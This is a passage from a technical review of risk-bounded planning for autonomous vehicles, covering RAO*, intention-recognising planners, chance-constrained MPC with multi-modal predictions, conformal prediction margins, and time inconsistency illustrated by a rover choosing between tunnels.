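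At the junction with the yielding and the aggressive driver, one plan waits for two observations and crosses only if both show the other car braking. Crossing after two braking observations carries a 0.51% risk. After the first, the other car brakes again with probability 0.72. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle stays where it is at no risk, so the execution risk at that point is 0.72 × 0.51%, or 0.37%. The first braking observation has probability 0.45, so the risk at the root is 0.45 × 0.37%, or 0.17%, compared with 7.3% for an open-loop crossing.

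The comparison slightly overstates the conditional plan's advantage, since that plan crosses in only 32.5% of cases. If waiting is the only alternative, branching does not change the first action, because an open-loop planner also waits and then replans. It can change the first action if the ego vehicle could also turn right and take a long detour. Every fixed sequence with a crossing breaks the 1% limit, so an open-loop planner compares the detour with waiting without ever crossing, and takes the detour. A conditional planner accounts for the 32.5% chance of crossing two steps from now, and may find that waiting is better.

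Adding up risk over branches can also hide a bad one. A plan that crosses after a single sighting has a risk of 0.45 × 1.85%, or 0.83%, when judged from the start. That is within the limit, although in the branch where the vehicle actually crosses the risk is 1.85%. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, criticise chance constraints for this averaging. They add that RAO* fixes the problem to some extent by enforcing the constraint from every belief in the tree that still has actions below it, not just from the root. With that rule the vehicle waits for the second sighting. (Without it, a replan can reject a crossing that the original plan had approved.)

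### Cutting branches that must break the limit

RAO* builds the tree incrementally. At each belief it has not explored yet, it uses an optimistic estimate of the reward to choose which part of the tree to expand next. It also estimates the remaining risk, and this estimate is never higher than the true minimum. If a branch exceeds the limit even with this estimate, every possible continuation would exceed it too, so RAO* prunes the branch.

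The crudest such estimate is zero risk for everything unexplored. With a 1% limit, that is already enough to do some pruning at the junction:

- Crossing at once has a 2.55% risk in the first step, so RAO* drops it without looking at the second.
- Crossing after one sighting has a 0.64% risk in the first step and survives. By the second step the total is 1.26%, and the branch goes.
- Crossing after two sightings reaches the far side with a total of 0.51%.

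A branch that survives pruning may still break the risk limit, as Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, so the planner has to check it again. The problem is worse if the search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. When RAO* is interrupted before it has explored one of the states, it estimates a risk of 1/4 for a plan whose true risk is 3/4. A car has a deadline for every decision and may have to stop the search early, so a low estimate is not enough to show that RAO*'s best plan so far is safe. Chatterjee and colleagues' own algorithm instead keeps upper bounds on the achievable risk, which start at 1 and fall as the search finds evidence.

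RAO*'s speed depends on the quality of the estimates. *Vulcan* (2018) notes that strong estimates are difficult to develop when the environment is not well known, and that in the worst case RAO* goes through every possible policy.

Sources also disagree about how good the final plan is. Santana and colleagues describe RAO*'s plans as optimal among deterministic ones, and *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) still describes them as optimal. Khonji and colleagues, in their proposal for a risk-aware vehicle architecture, write that RAO* does not always find the optimum and gives no bound on how far it falls short. The paper with Jasour and Williams says one can construct a case in which RAO* reports that no plan over the full horizon exists, even though one does.

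That paper also points out that the most rewarding actions may use up the whole risk budget before the plan reaches its horizon. It accepts plans that end early, on the grounds that many vehicles have a safe manoeuvre available at any time. Its example is an underwater glider, which can float to the surface, but a car halfway through a left turn has no comparable manoeuvre.

Even the best deterministic plan can earn much less than a randomised one. At the junction, a randomised planner could satisfy the 1% limit by crossing immediately in 13% of cases, chosen at random, since 0.13 × 7.28% is 0.95%. Khonji, Jasour and Williams argue that users rarely trust chance in safety-critical decisions, and they would have good reason to distrust this plan, because each immediate crossing would still carry the full 7.28% risk.

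### From a fixed forecast to recognising manoeuvres

The group's first driving planners date from 2018, when Deyo's master's thesis introduced an incremental version of RAO* for planning online and modelled traffic with manoeuvres, some of variable duration. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues (2019) computed a library of manoeuvres for the ego vehicle and an initial plan before the drive, so that the planner could look up manoeuvres quickly on the road.

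That planner used fixed probabilities for what other drivers would do, which does not work well in traffic. A slow car alone in the right-hand lane will probably stay there, but the same car behind an even slower one will probably pull out. A fixed forecast makes the ego vehicle either reckless in the second case or overly cautious in the first, depending on which case it was tuned to. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed forecast with one that the planner updates as it observes the other cars.

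The system first needs a model of each manoeuvre. Several people drove the other car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, 100 times for the left-turn scenario. For each manoeuvre, the software aligns the recorded trajectories in time and computes the mean position and the spread at every time step. The result is a probabilistic flow tube, a sequence of bell curves describing where a car performing the manoeuvre is likely to be.

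On the road, a Bayesian filter compares the last few positions of each car with every tube in the library. It multiplies the probability densities of the positions and weights the result by the previous belief to get a probability for each manoeuvre and for how far through it the car is. Multiplying the densities treats the deviations as independent, although a car half a metre to the left of the average path now will still be there a tenth of a second later. The windows of recent positions also overlap from one update to the next, so the filter, as written, uses the same position several times. Both shortcuts make the filter overconfident.

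The system then projects the manoeuvres forward, takes the likely positions from the tubes, and puts the resulting probabilities into the POMDP. RAO* searches for the optimal conditional plan among those that keep the probability of a near collision with any car within the limit. It uses the straight-line distance to the goal to guide the search. By the time the system replans, the intentions have changed and little of the old tree is reusable, so the planner usually builds a new one.

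To keep the tree small, the system deletes every predicted future with a probability below 0.0001 (0.01%), which removes about 90% of the possible manoeuvre states. The deleted futures no longer count towards the calculated risk. If the risk limit is 0.1%, ten deleted futures just below the threshold would have a combined probability almost equal to the limit.

### Left turns and lane changes

Huang and colleagues tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 1,000 trials for each planner in each scenario. In the first scenario, the ego vehicle has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which randomly either drives on or slows down to yield. In the second, it starts in the middle of a two-lane road with three slower cars around it, each of which can stay in its lane or change lanes. The ego vehicle has to reach the end of the road as quickly as possible.

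For comparison, a conservative planner assigned equal probability to every manoeuvre the other car could make. A risky planner assumed in the left-turn test that the other car was certain to yield. A third planner turned whenever the oncoming car's deceleration exceeded a threshold.

| Scenario | Planner | Trials without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Conservative | 100% | 9.60 s |
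| Left turn | Risky | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Left turn | Deceleration rule | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Left turn | MIT, 0.1% limit | 100% | 8.64 s |
| Lane change | Conservative | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Lane change | Risky | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Lane change | MIT, 0.1% limit | 100% | 24.67 s |
| Lane change | MIT, 1% limit | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

The MIT planner was about one second faster than the conservative planner at the left turn and about two seconds faster at the lane change, with no visible loss of safety. The deceleration rule was slower than the MIT planner and still crashed in 18% of trials, because drivers who go straight sometimes slow down slightly halfway.

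A planner with a true collision rate as high as about 0.3% could still complete a thousand trials without a collision, so the runs at the 0.1% limit are too few to confirm that the planner met it. The two failures in 1,000 lane changes fit the 1% limit better, though that limit covers near collisions over each plan, while the table counts collisions over a whole trial.

The experiment shows that recognising intentions helps a good deal, but it does not measure what branching contributes. That would require comparison with a planner that had the same recognition system but searched only fixed sequences, and none of the competing planners combined the two. The MIT planner also searched only two actions ahead. At the junction, a plan to wait twice and then cross needs three actions even if the whole crossing counts as one, so the planner could find the crossing only by replanning after the first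 sighting.

The horizon is short because of computing time. With three other cars and two actions, the search took 0.191 seconds, just under the 0.2 seconds available for each decision at five decisions a second. Three cars with three possible manoeuvres each have 27 combinations per step, or 729 over two steps and 19,683 over three. Huang and colleagues concede that two steps are not ideal and rely on replanning to catch dangers further ahead. But if a danger appears only at the third step, there may be no acceptable plan left by the time the planner finds it, and they do not prove recursive feasibility.

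### Why a short horizon does not make the problem easy

Without a risk limit, ordinary search can find the best plan for a small, fixed number of steps in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the number of states, actions and observations. Khonji and colleagues prove that adding a risk limit in the form of a chance constraint makes the problem NP-hard, even if the plan covers only two steps and the vehicle can observe everything.

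The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pick the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each item becomes a situation that may arise after the first step. Acting in that situation earns the item's value and adds risk equal to its weight. The planner could decide each situation separately if there were no limit on risk, but under a limit, a risk taken in one branch leaves less for the others, so it has to consider them together.

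This worst-case result does not make it hard to plan a left turn across one oncoming car, but the vehicle needs a safe fallback for when the search does not finish in time.

Khonji and colleagues also present an approximation scheme in which the designer chooses a tolerance $\delta$ and the algorithm returns a plan with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible reward. It rounds the rewards to a coarse scale, which leaves far fewer totals to consider, and finds the least risky plan for each total. The rounding can reduce the reward, for example by making the trip a second longer, but it does not relax the risk limit, which is the right trade-off for driving.

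The running time is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\,|A|^{3h}\,|O|^{3(h-1)}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|O|$ the number of observations and $h$ the number of steps. This is polynomial for any fixed $h$, but $h$ is in the exponent. With two actions, 27 observations and a 10% tolerance, the formula gives about 13 million for two steps and 2 trillion for three. Khonji and colleagues consider the fixed horizon realistic because self-driving vehicles plan no more than about 10 seconds ahead. What counts is the number of decisions in those seconds, though, and with ten of them the scheme is useless in real time.

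McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm with the opposite trade-off for problems without hidden states. It gives up no reward but may exceed the constraint by a small amount that the designer chooses. To enforce a hard 1% limit, the designer could set the constraint to 0.9% and the tolerance to 0.1%.

Another way to save time is to let histories that lead to the same state share one node instead of giving each its own branch. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) recasts the driving problem this way. For a three-lane highway with six other cars and six steps, this reduces about 32 million nodes to 20,576. The exact solution still took 4.2 seconds with a 5% risk limit, and a faster approximate method took 1.2 seconds. At four steps the times were 0.17 and 0.10 seconds, so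 this planner could plan about four steps ahead when making five decisions a second.

Merging histories works only if the present state contains all the evidence about the other drivers. In the highway model, human drivers drift away from the centre of their lane before they change lanes, so a car's position indicates what its driver is about to do. At the junction, two histories that end with the cars in the same place can lead to very different beliefs, and merging them would discard the observations of braking.

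### Drivers outside the library

All of these risk figures assume that other drivers choose from the manoeuvres in the library. Huang and colleagues programmed the other cars in the CARLA tests to do this, and gave the ego vehicle the exact position of every car. Under these conditions, the manoeuvre the system rated most likely was correct in 96.2% of left-turn cases and 98.5% of lane-change cases. Most of the left-turn errors were dangerous ones, in which the filter mistook a car that was driving on for one that was slowing down.

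Real drivers do things that a library of two or three manoeuvres doesn't include, such as braking for a pothole and speeding up again, or starting to yield and then changing their minds. Neither the filter nor Li's planner has a category for such drivers.

At the junction, even a small share of drivers who fit neither known type can make the planner underestimate the risk. Suppose 2% of drivers brake like yielding ones while the ego vehicle waits, then behave like aggressive ones as soon as it sets off. The other 98% are evenly split between the two known types. After two sightings of braking, the planner still computes a risk of 0.51%, but the true risk is 1.05%, which is over the limit. More sightings do not close the gap, because further braking rules out only the ordinary aggressive drivers. The computed risk approaches 0.30% and the true risk 0.85%.

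A larger library would help with behaviour that someone has recorded. Khonji and colleagues propose to keep recording the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles during operation, but each added manoeuvre creates more branches, and the search already reaches its time limit with three per car. Checking whether a car fits the library at all would take less computation. If the car's track is improbable under every tube, the raw densities are all low, and the planner could respond by keeping its distance. The filter of Huang and colleagues computes these densities but then rescales them to add up to 1, which hides the fact that they were all low. The check would still miss a driver who appears to be yielding until the ego vehicle is in the junction.

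## The Delft planner and its successors: safety margins from predicted trajectories

Li's planner and the MIT planner choose from a short list of accelerations or manoeuvres, but a car can steer, accelerate and brake by any amount within its limits. Trajectory optimisers handle these continuous choices by starting with a rough path and improving it in small steps, but each safety requirement must be written as an inequality about positions, such as "stay at least 3.6 metres from this point". A planner that uses such an optimiser therefore has to convert its chance constraint into a minimum distance, made up of the gap the vehicles would need even if the prediction were exact and a safety margin for prediction errors.

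Zhou, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), from Delft University of Technology and MIT, combine such an optimiser with a POMDP in *Joint Multi-Policy Behavior Estimation and Receding-Horizon Trajectory Planning for Automated Urban Driving*. The paper cites as motivation the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars in which the MIT and Cornell vehicles collided after a failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intentions.

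### A POMDP for prediction, an optimiser for steering

The hidden state of each other vehicle is its driver's intention to go straight, turn or stop. For each intention, a POMDP solver computes how that driver would choose a speed, given the path the ego vehicle last planned. The rewards in this POMDP are the other driver's, with a gain for progress, −100 for a collision and −1 for speeding up or slowing down. A separate filter updates the belief in each intention by comparing the vehicles' actual movements with the model.

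The optimiser receives the predicted paths and their probabilities. It computes steering and acceleration for the next 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the new plan goes back to the POMDP solver for the next round.

The predictions therefore respond to the ego vehicle's plan, but one round late. The optimiser treats the predicted paths as fixed while it searches. Unlike Li's planner, it cannot account, within a single plan, for another driver slowing down in response to the ego vehicle pulling ahead.

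Zhou and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated T-junction with four other vehicles. At first the ego vehicle slows down and waits, because it cannot predict which vehicles will turn. It moves forward once the intentions of two of the vehicles are fairly clear, holds its speed while another might still go straight, and completes its left turn when that vehicle stops to give way.

One round of prediction and planning took 0.42 seconds on average on a laptop, so about four steps of the old plan pass before a new one is ready. The POMDP solver used nearly 78% of that time. To measure its contribution, Zhou and colleagues also ran the optimiser with a much simpler prediction, in which every vehicle keeps a constant speed. The average clearance to other vehicles was 7.11 with the POMDP and 6.97 without it, and the minimum was 3.05 with it and 2.88 without it. These figures are presumably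 in metres, which would mean the solver added less than 20 centimetres to each. The paper gives no collision rate, so the experiment does not test the chance constraint.

### A density threshold is not a risk limit

The Delft planner describes each vehicle's future position as a sum of bell curves, one per intention, weighted by the beliefs $p_j$. At every step, the ego vehicle has to stay out of the region where this density reaches a threshold:

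$$\sum_j p_j\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \hat{s}_j, \sigma^2) \ge p_\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{s}_j$ is the predicted position under intention $j$. If the regions for two intentions overlap, the planner draws the smallest ellipse that encloses both. It then enlarges the ellipse by the size of the ego vehicle. Ellipses suit an optimiser because their boundaries are smooth.

Zhou and colleagues call $p_\varepsilon$ the maximum probability of a collision and set it to 0.01. But the density is a probability per square metre, so a threshold on it does not fix the probability of a collision. For a single circular Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the other vehicle ends up outside the forbidden region is $2\pi\sigma^2 p_\varepsilon$, which is 6.3% if $\sigma$ is 1 metre and 25% if it is 2 metres. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 2.4 metres, the region shrinks as the uncertainty grows,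 and at 4 metres it vanishes, so the ego vehicle would plan as if the other vehicle were not there.

Unlikely intentions can vanish too. With a belief of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the density peaks at 0.008, and the formula lets the ego vehicle drive straight through the predicted position. (When the regions don't overlap, the planner uses a separate ellipse for each bell curve, and the paper does not make clear whether the curves keep their weights.)

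### The margin for a bell curve

A margin that does correspond to a fixed probability is easy to derive in one dimension. Suppose the gap $D$ between two cars at some future step follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the cars need a gap of at least $d$. The probability of a smaller gap is

$$P(D < d) = \Phi\left(\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. This probability is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when

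$$\mu - z\,\sigma \ge d, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon)$$

The planner subtracts $z$ standard deviations from the mean gap and checks that the remaining gap is large enough. This inequality contains no probabilities, so an optimiser can use it directly.

If the cars must stay 2 metres apart and $\sigma$ is 1 metre, a 95% requirement gives $z = 1.645$ and the planned mean gap must be 3.64 metres. At 99.9%, $z$ is 3.09 and the mean gap must be 5.09 metres. Adding less than 1.5 metres cuts the risk by a factor of 50 because the tails of a bell curve shrink so quickly.

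Real prediction errors may not thin out like that. Zhang, Sun and Haesaert (2024), in *Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion*, also give the multiplier for a planner that knows only the mean and standard deviation. It has to replace $z$ with $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which covers every distribution with those two values:

| Required probability | Mean gap if errors follow a bell curve | Mean gap for any error distribution |
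|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.64 m | 6.36 m |
| 99.9% | 5.09 m | 33.61 m |

At 99.9%, the 5-metre gap appears safe mostly because of the assumed shape of the error curve. Few datasets contain enough rare errors to check that shape, but a 34-metre gap would make most junctions impassable.

### Several possible manoeuvres

A single bell curve describes a car that may turn or go straight very badly. Its mean lies between the two paths, where the car will almost certainly not be, and its standard deviation has to be large enough to reach both. Planners therefore keep a separate curve for each manoeuvre, usually called a mode, and average the risks:

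$$\sum_j p_j\, \varepsilon_j \le \varepsilon$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of mode $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is the risk of a violation if it occurs.

Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, working with engineers from Ford, applied this to intersections in *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections* (2021). Their planner draws an ellipse around the other car and replaces the ellipse's curved boundary with a straight line on the side facing the ego vehicle's intended path. Only the distance to the line then matters, so the one-dimensional margin applies.

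The 2021 planner keeps the average within the limit by requiring every mode to meet that limit, so each $\varepsilon_j$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This is always sufficient, but Nair and colleagues themselves call it conservative, because an unlikely manoeuvre gets the same margin as a likely one.

A trained network predicts 16 modes for the other car's motion. The planner keeps the three most probable and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so the discarded modes no longer count towards the risk, as in the MIT planner. The planner limits the risk to 5% at each of ten steps, so the bound on the risk over the whole two-second plan could be as high as 50%.

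The 2021 planner adds feedback. Its plan contains rules for adjusting the steering and acceleration if the other car deviates from its predicted path, with separate rules for each mode once the predictions differ enough to tell the modes apart. In the CARLA simulator, Nair and colleagues compared it with a version that had to find one fixed sequence of steering and acceleration inputs for all modes. When the ego vehicle turned right while another car turned left into the same road, the fixed-sequence version found an acceptable plan in 78% of its attempts and the feedback version in 100%. Feedback raised the average solving time from under 2 milliseconds to 64 milliseconds. The comparison used only four starting conditions per scenario.

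The group's next planner also splits the risk among the modes. Suppose the other driver yields with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1, and the risk limit is 5%. Applying the limit to each mode separately requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations in both. The planner could instead allow a 1% risk if the driver yields and 41% if the driver drives on, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% is also 5%. The margin then grows to 2.33 standard deviations for the yielding mode and shrinks to 0.23 for the other. This can allow a plan that an unlikely manoeuvre would otherwise block.

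Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*, choose the split and the plan together in one optimisation. They compared three versions in CARLA from 50 starting conditions per scenario, with a 2% limit:

| Scenario | Plan | Limit | Attempts that found a plan | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Fixed sequence | Same for every mode | 81.14% | 14 ms |
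| Left turn | With feedback | Same for every mode | 98.37% | 32 ms |
| Left turn | With feedback | Split among modes | 99.88% | 40 ms |
| Lane change | Fixed sequence | Same for every mode | 82.55% | 36 ms |
| Lane change | With feedback | Same for every mode | 96.08% | 325 ms |
| Lane change | With feedback | Split among modes | 98.76% | 397 ms |

The first two versions in each scenario use the same predictions and limits, so the table allows a comparison that was missing from the MIT tests. Feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Splitting the risk contributes less, though the remaining failures matter. At five attempts a second, a failure rate of 1.63% leaves the car without a new plan about every 12 seconds, and a rate of 0.12% about every three minutes.

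CARLA paused while the planners computed, so the lane-change version could take twice as long as its 0.2-second step without penalty. For a road test, Nair and colleagues divided the computation among several threads to send commands ten times a second. A real car on a test site changed lanes near two virtual cars. The fixed-sequence version could no longer find an acceptable plan and handed over to a backup controller that kept the lane and braked gently, while the new planner completed the manoeuvre. The new planner also kept a larger sideways distance when the car ahead had a 90% chance of changing lanes than when the chance was 10%.

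The published method caps the margin at two standard deviations, which covers 97.7% of a normal distribution. A 2% limit requires 98%, so the experiments cannot have enforced the limit exactly as described.

Splitting also has the weakness that Zhitnikov and Indelman found in averaging over branches. In the example with the 41% allowance, the ego vehicle has almost no margin if the other driver does go on. The 2023 planner lets the risk in any one mode rise to 50%. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) also considers limiting the conditional value-at-risk, an average over the worst outcomes that reflects how severe a violation is as well as how likely.

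A planner can also reach a point where it can't find a feasible plan. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* compares three planners for multi-modal predictions and proves recursive feasibility for the robust one, under assumptions about how the prediction uncertainty develops. The contingency planner drives less cautiously than the basic version, but the paper does not prove recursive feasibility for it.

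### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin without assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The designer runs the predictor on recorded trajectories that it was not trained on, measures its errors, and sorts these calibration errors by size.

With 99 calibration errors and a 5% limit, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error makes 100 in total. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with $n$ calibration errors, the margin is the error with rank

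$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the planner treats the pedestrian as possibly being anywhere within 0.8 metres of the predicted position and adds that distance to the required gap. A poor predictor produces a wide margin, but the 5% still holds.

Strict limits require a lot of data. For a 1% limit, the designer needs at least 99 errors to get a finite margin, and with exactly 99, the margin is the largest of them. For a 0.1% limit, 99 errors are too few because the formula sets the margin to the 100th smallest error, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite. The designer needs at least 999 errors for that limit.

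In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues build these margins into a receding-horizon planner. They divide the risk limit equally among all the steps of a drive. Because the vehicle carries out only the first action of each plan, its safety depends only on the predictions for one step ahead. If the errors in all these predictions stay within their margins, the vehicle is safe for the whole drive. This guarantee is stronger than Li's constraint, which allows each new plan a new 1% risk. However, the proof assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

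Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner on a car crossing a CARLA intersection with four pedestrians who walk at random speeds to random goals. The planner makes a new five-second plan twice a second. They trained the predictor on 1,000 recorded trajectories and calibrated it on another 1,500. They divided a 5% violation limit over 30 steps, leaving 0.17% for each, so the rank formula gives the second-largest of the 1,500 errors. In 100 test runs, the car came too close to a pedestrian once. A planner with a true violation rate of 5% would have at most one violation in 100 runs only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the limit.

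The proof does not fully cover the test. The runs lasted 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues used 30 in the calculation because they had too few trajectories for 60. At 0.17% per step, the bound for a full run is 10%. For each look-ahead time, they also used the smallest of the margins computed for different moments in the run. They also replaced the hard probabilistic safety constraint with a penalty for violating it, so that the optimiser would always return a plan.

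*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) addresses cases where replanning finds no acceptable plan. In its example with a robot and three pedestrians, a benchmark planner classifies the target as safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, so it has no acceptable plan. The new planner keeps a safe route throughout. Its regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the earlier method, so its margins were slightly tighter.

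A margin can also cover errors in the model of the ego vehicle. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (July 2026), Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros run planned controls on the real system and record the largest deviation from the planned path. They then enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by the resulting conformal margin, and any ordinary planner can solve the tightened problem. Using the largest deviation over the whole path avoids dividing the risk among steps.

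They tested this in simulation on a car-like vehicle that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and on a small drone. Each had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems with five fixed obstacles. At a required probability of 90%, every plan the method returned for the drone reached its goal safely, compared with about 55% when the planner treated the model as exact. The method returned fewer plans as the required probability rose, because the larger margins ruled out more routes. The highest probability tested was 90%, far below what driving requires, and the tests included no other road users.

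The success rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan, whereas the conformal guarantee covers all problems. If errors exceed the margin in 10% of all problems and the planner solves only 60% of them, that 10% could all be among the solved problems, and up to one in six of the plans it carries out could fail. This did not happen in the tests, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

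### An average over situations

Natraj and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to each task separately. The 5% error rate for pedestrians is also an average over situations like those in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the recorded crossings are quiet, and the prediction error exceeds the margin in 1% of them. The other 10% are outside a school, where the error exceeds the margin in 41% of crossings. The average is the promised 5%, but the margin is unreliable outside the school. Calibrating the school crossing separately would fix this if someone has recognised that it is different and has enough recordings from it.

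The 5% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the rate for an unlucky sample can be higher. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule to guard against this. With 1,000 errors, a 5% limit and 99% confidence that the limit holds for the sample drawn, the stricter rule selects the 998th smallest error, while the ordinary rule selects the 951st.

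A more serious difficulty is that future errors may not follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that can change after calibration. Robust conformal prediction allows for such changes with a margin that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one. The designer still has to decide how large a change to expect, but mispredictions in real traffic have come from situations that developers did not anticipate.

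### When the car changes how people behave

The ego vehicle causes some of the change. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car does not affect how pedestrians walk, which they consider approximately true if it drives cautiously. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not valid calibration data for a car that accelerates. The problem is circular because the margin determines how the car drives, its driving affects how pedestrians move, and their movements determine what the margin should have been. Worst-case reachable sets avoid this circularity by covering everything a pedestrian could physically do, but they would make the car wait much more.

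Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin during the drive. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) calculates the margin from the prediction errors just observed and needs no recordings made beforehand. In the usual form of the method, the margin grows after each error that exceeds it and shrinks after each one that does not. For a 5% target, each increase is 19 times as large as each decrease, so in the long run about one error in 20 exceeds the margin.

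*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses these margins to build a shield that blocks unsafe actions while a POMDP planner searches for the most rewarding ones.

A guarantee on the long-run average miss rate is weak protection for a car. At ten predictions a second, a 5% miss rate allows 30 misses a minute, and all of them could occur in the same three seconds, just as a pedestrian does something new. The safety margin widens only after the first misses, and by then the car may be too close to the pedestrian to stop in time.

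*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates after each change in the car's behaviour. It repeats a cycle of driving, measuring errors and updating the controller, and gives conditions under which the cycle converges. In simulations with two and three road users, its success rates were up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim to keep the car safe during the cycle as well as at the end. The car starts with a margin wide enough for any plan it might use, perhaps 2 metres, and drives the same plan many times. They then calculate a new margin from the recorded errors and add an allowance for the next change of plan. Suppose the margin calculated from the errors is 1.2 metres, and each change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres. If the next plan differs by up to 0.4 m/s², the allowance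 is 0.2 metres and the total margin is 1.4 metres.

This works if small changes in driving cause only small changes in walking, and if someone knows the factor that connects them. But if the car arrives slightly more slowly, a pedestrian at the kerb may cross instead of waiting, and end up several metres from the predicted position. The method also needs many runs of the same plan in the same kind of encounter, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a street.

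## A two-tunnel example: why replanning can contradict the original plan

Average risk can be within the limit even when the risk in one situation, or on one branch of a single plan, is far above it. If the vehicle reaches such a branch and replans under the same limit, it rejects the action that the original plan prescribed. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this conflict with a rover in a cave.

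### The rover's choice

The rover can take tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. At the start, tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. If the rover heads for A, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether there are rocks. If the sensor reports rocks, the probability that A is rocky rises to 0.8, so driving through it has an expected cost of 8. If the sensor reports no rocks, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely.

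In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, choosing B at the start earns 10 at a cost of 5. Heading for A and driving through it whatever the sensor reports earns 12. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which just meets the limit, and no other plan earns as much.

In half the runs, the rover enters a tunnel that is probably rocky, at an expected cost of 8, although it could still switch to B and stay within the limit. The plan is acceptable only because the lucky branch offsets the unlucky one on average. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from how the problem is set up, so a better solver would not remove it.

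The plan also violates Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming depends. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for the situation the vehicle has reached. After a report of rocks, the plan is to drive through A, but the best choice under a limit of 5 is B. The planner can justify A only by counting the branch in which the sensor reports no rocks and the rover incurs a cost of only 2, which can no longer happen. A planner that starts afresh from the current belief ignores that branch and chooses B.

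The rover earns less by replanning than it would with either fixed choice. It heads for A because the plan's expected reward is 12, then turns away in half of the runs. In simulation, it earned 6.12 on average, compared with the 10 it would have earned by going to B from the start.

*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) calls a series of planning problems time consistent if the strategy computed at the start remains optimal for all the later problems. Constraints on averages can break this property even when nothing is hidden. Moshe Haviv published an example in 1996, which *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) re-examined. In this example, the share of time spent in bad states may be at most 12.5% on average. In half of the runs, the system lands by chance in a region where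 the share is 20%. In the other half, there is a choice between a very rewarding option with a share of 10% and a poorer one with a lower share. The rewarding option is within the limit by itself, but it would bring the average to 15%, so the optimal plan has to take the poorer one. Bad luck in one branch therefore rules out a harmless choice in the other, which is the reverse of the rover example, where good luck in one branch permits a harmful choice in the other.

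Chong and colleagues partly defend such plans by proving that they stay optimal in each branch if the limit there changes to whatever the other branches leave over. For the rover, the branch without rocks uses 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the allowed 5. That leaves 4 for the branch with rocks, which has probability 0.5, so the limit there is 4 / 0.5 = 8, and tunnel A meets it exactly.

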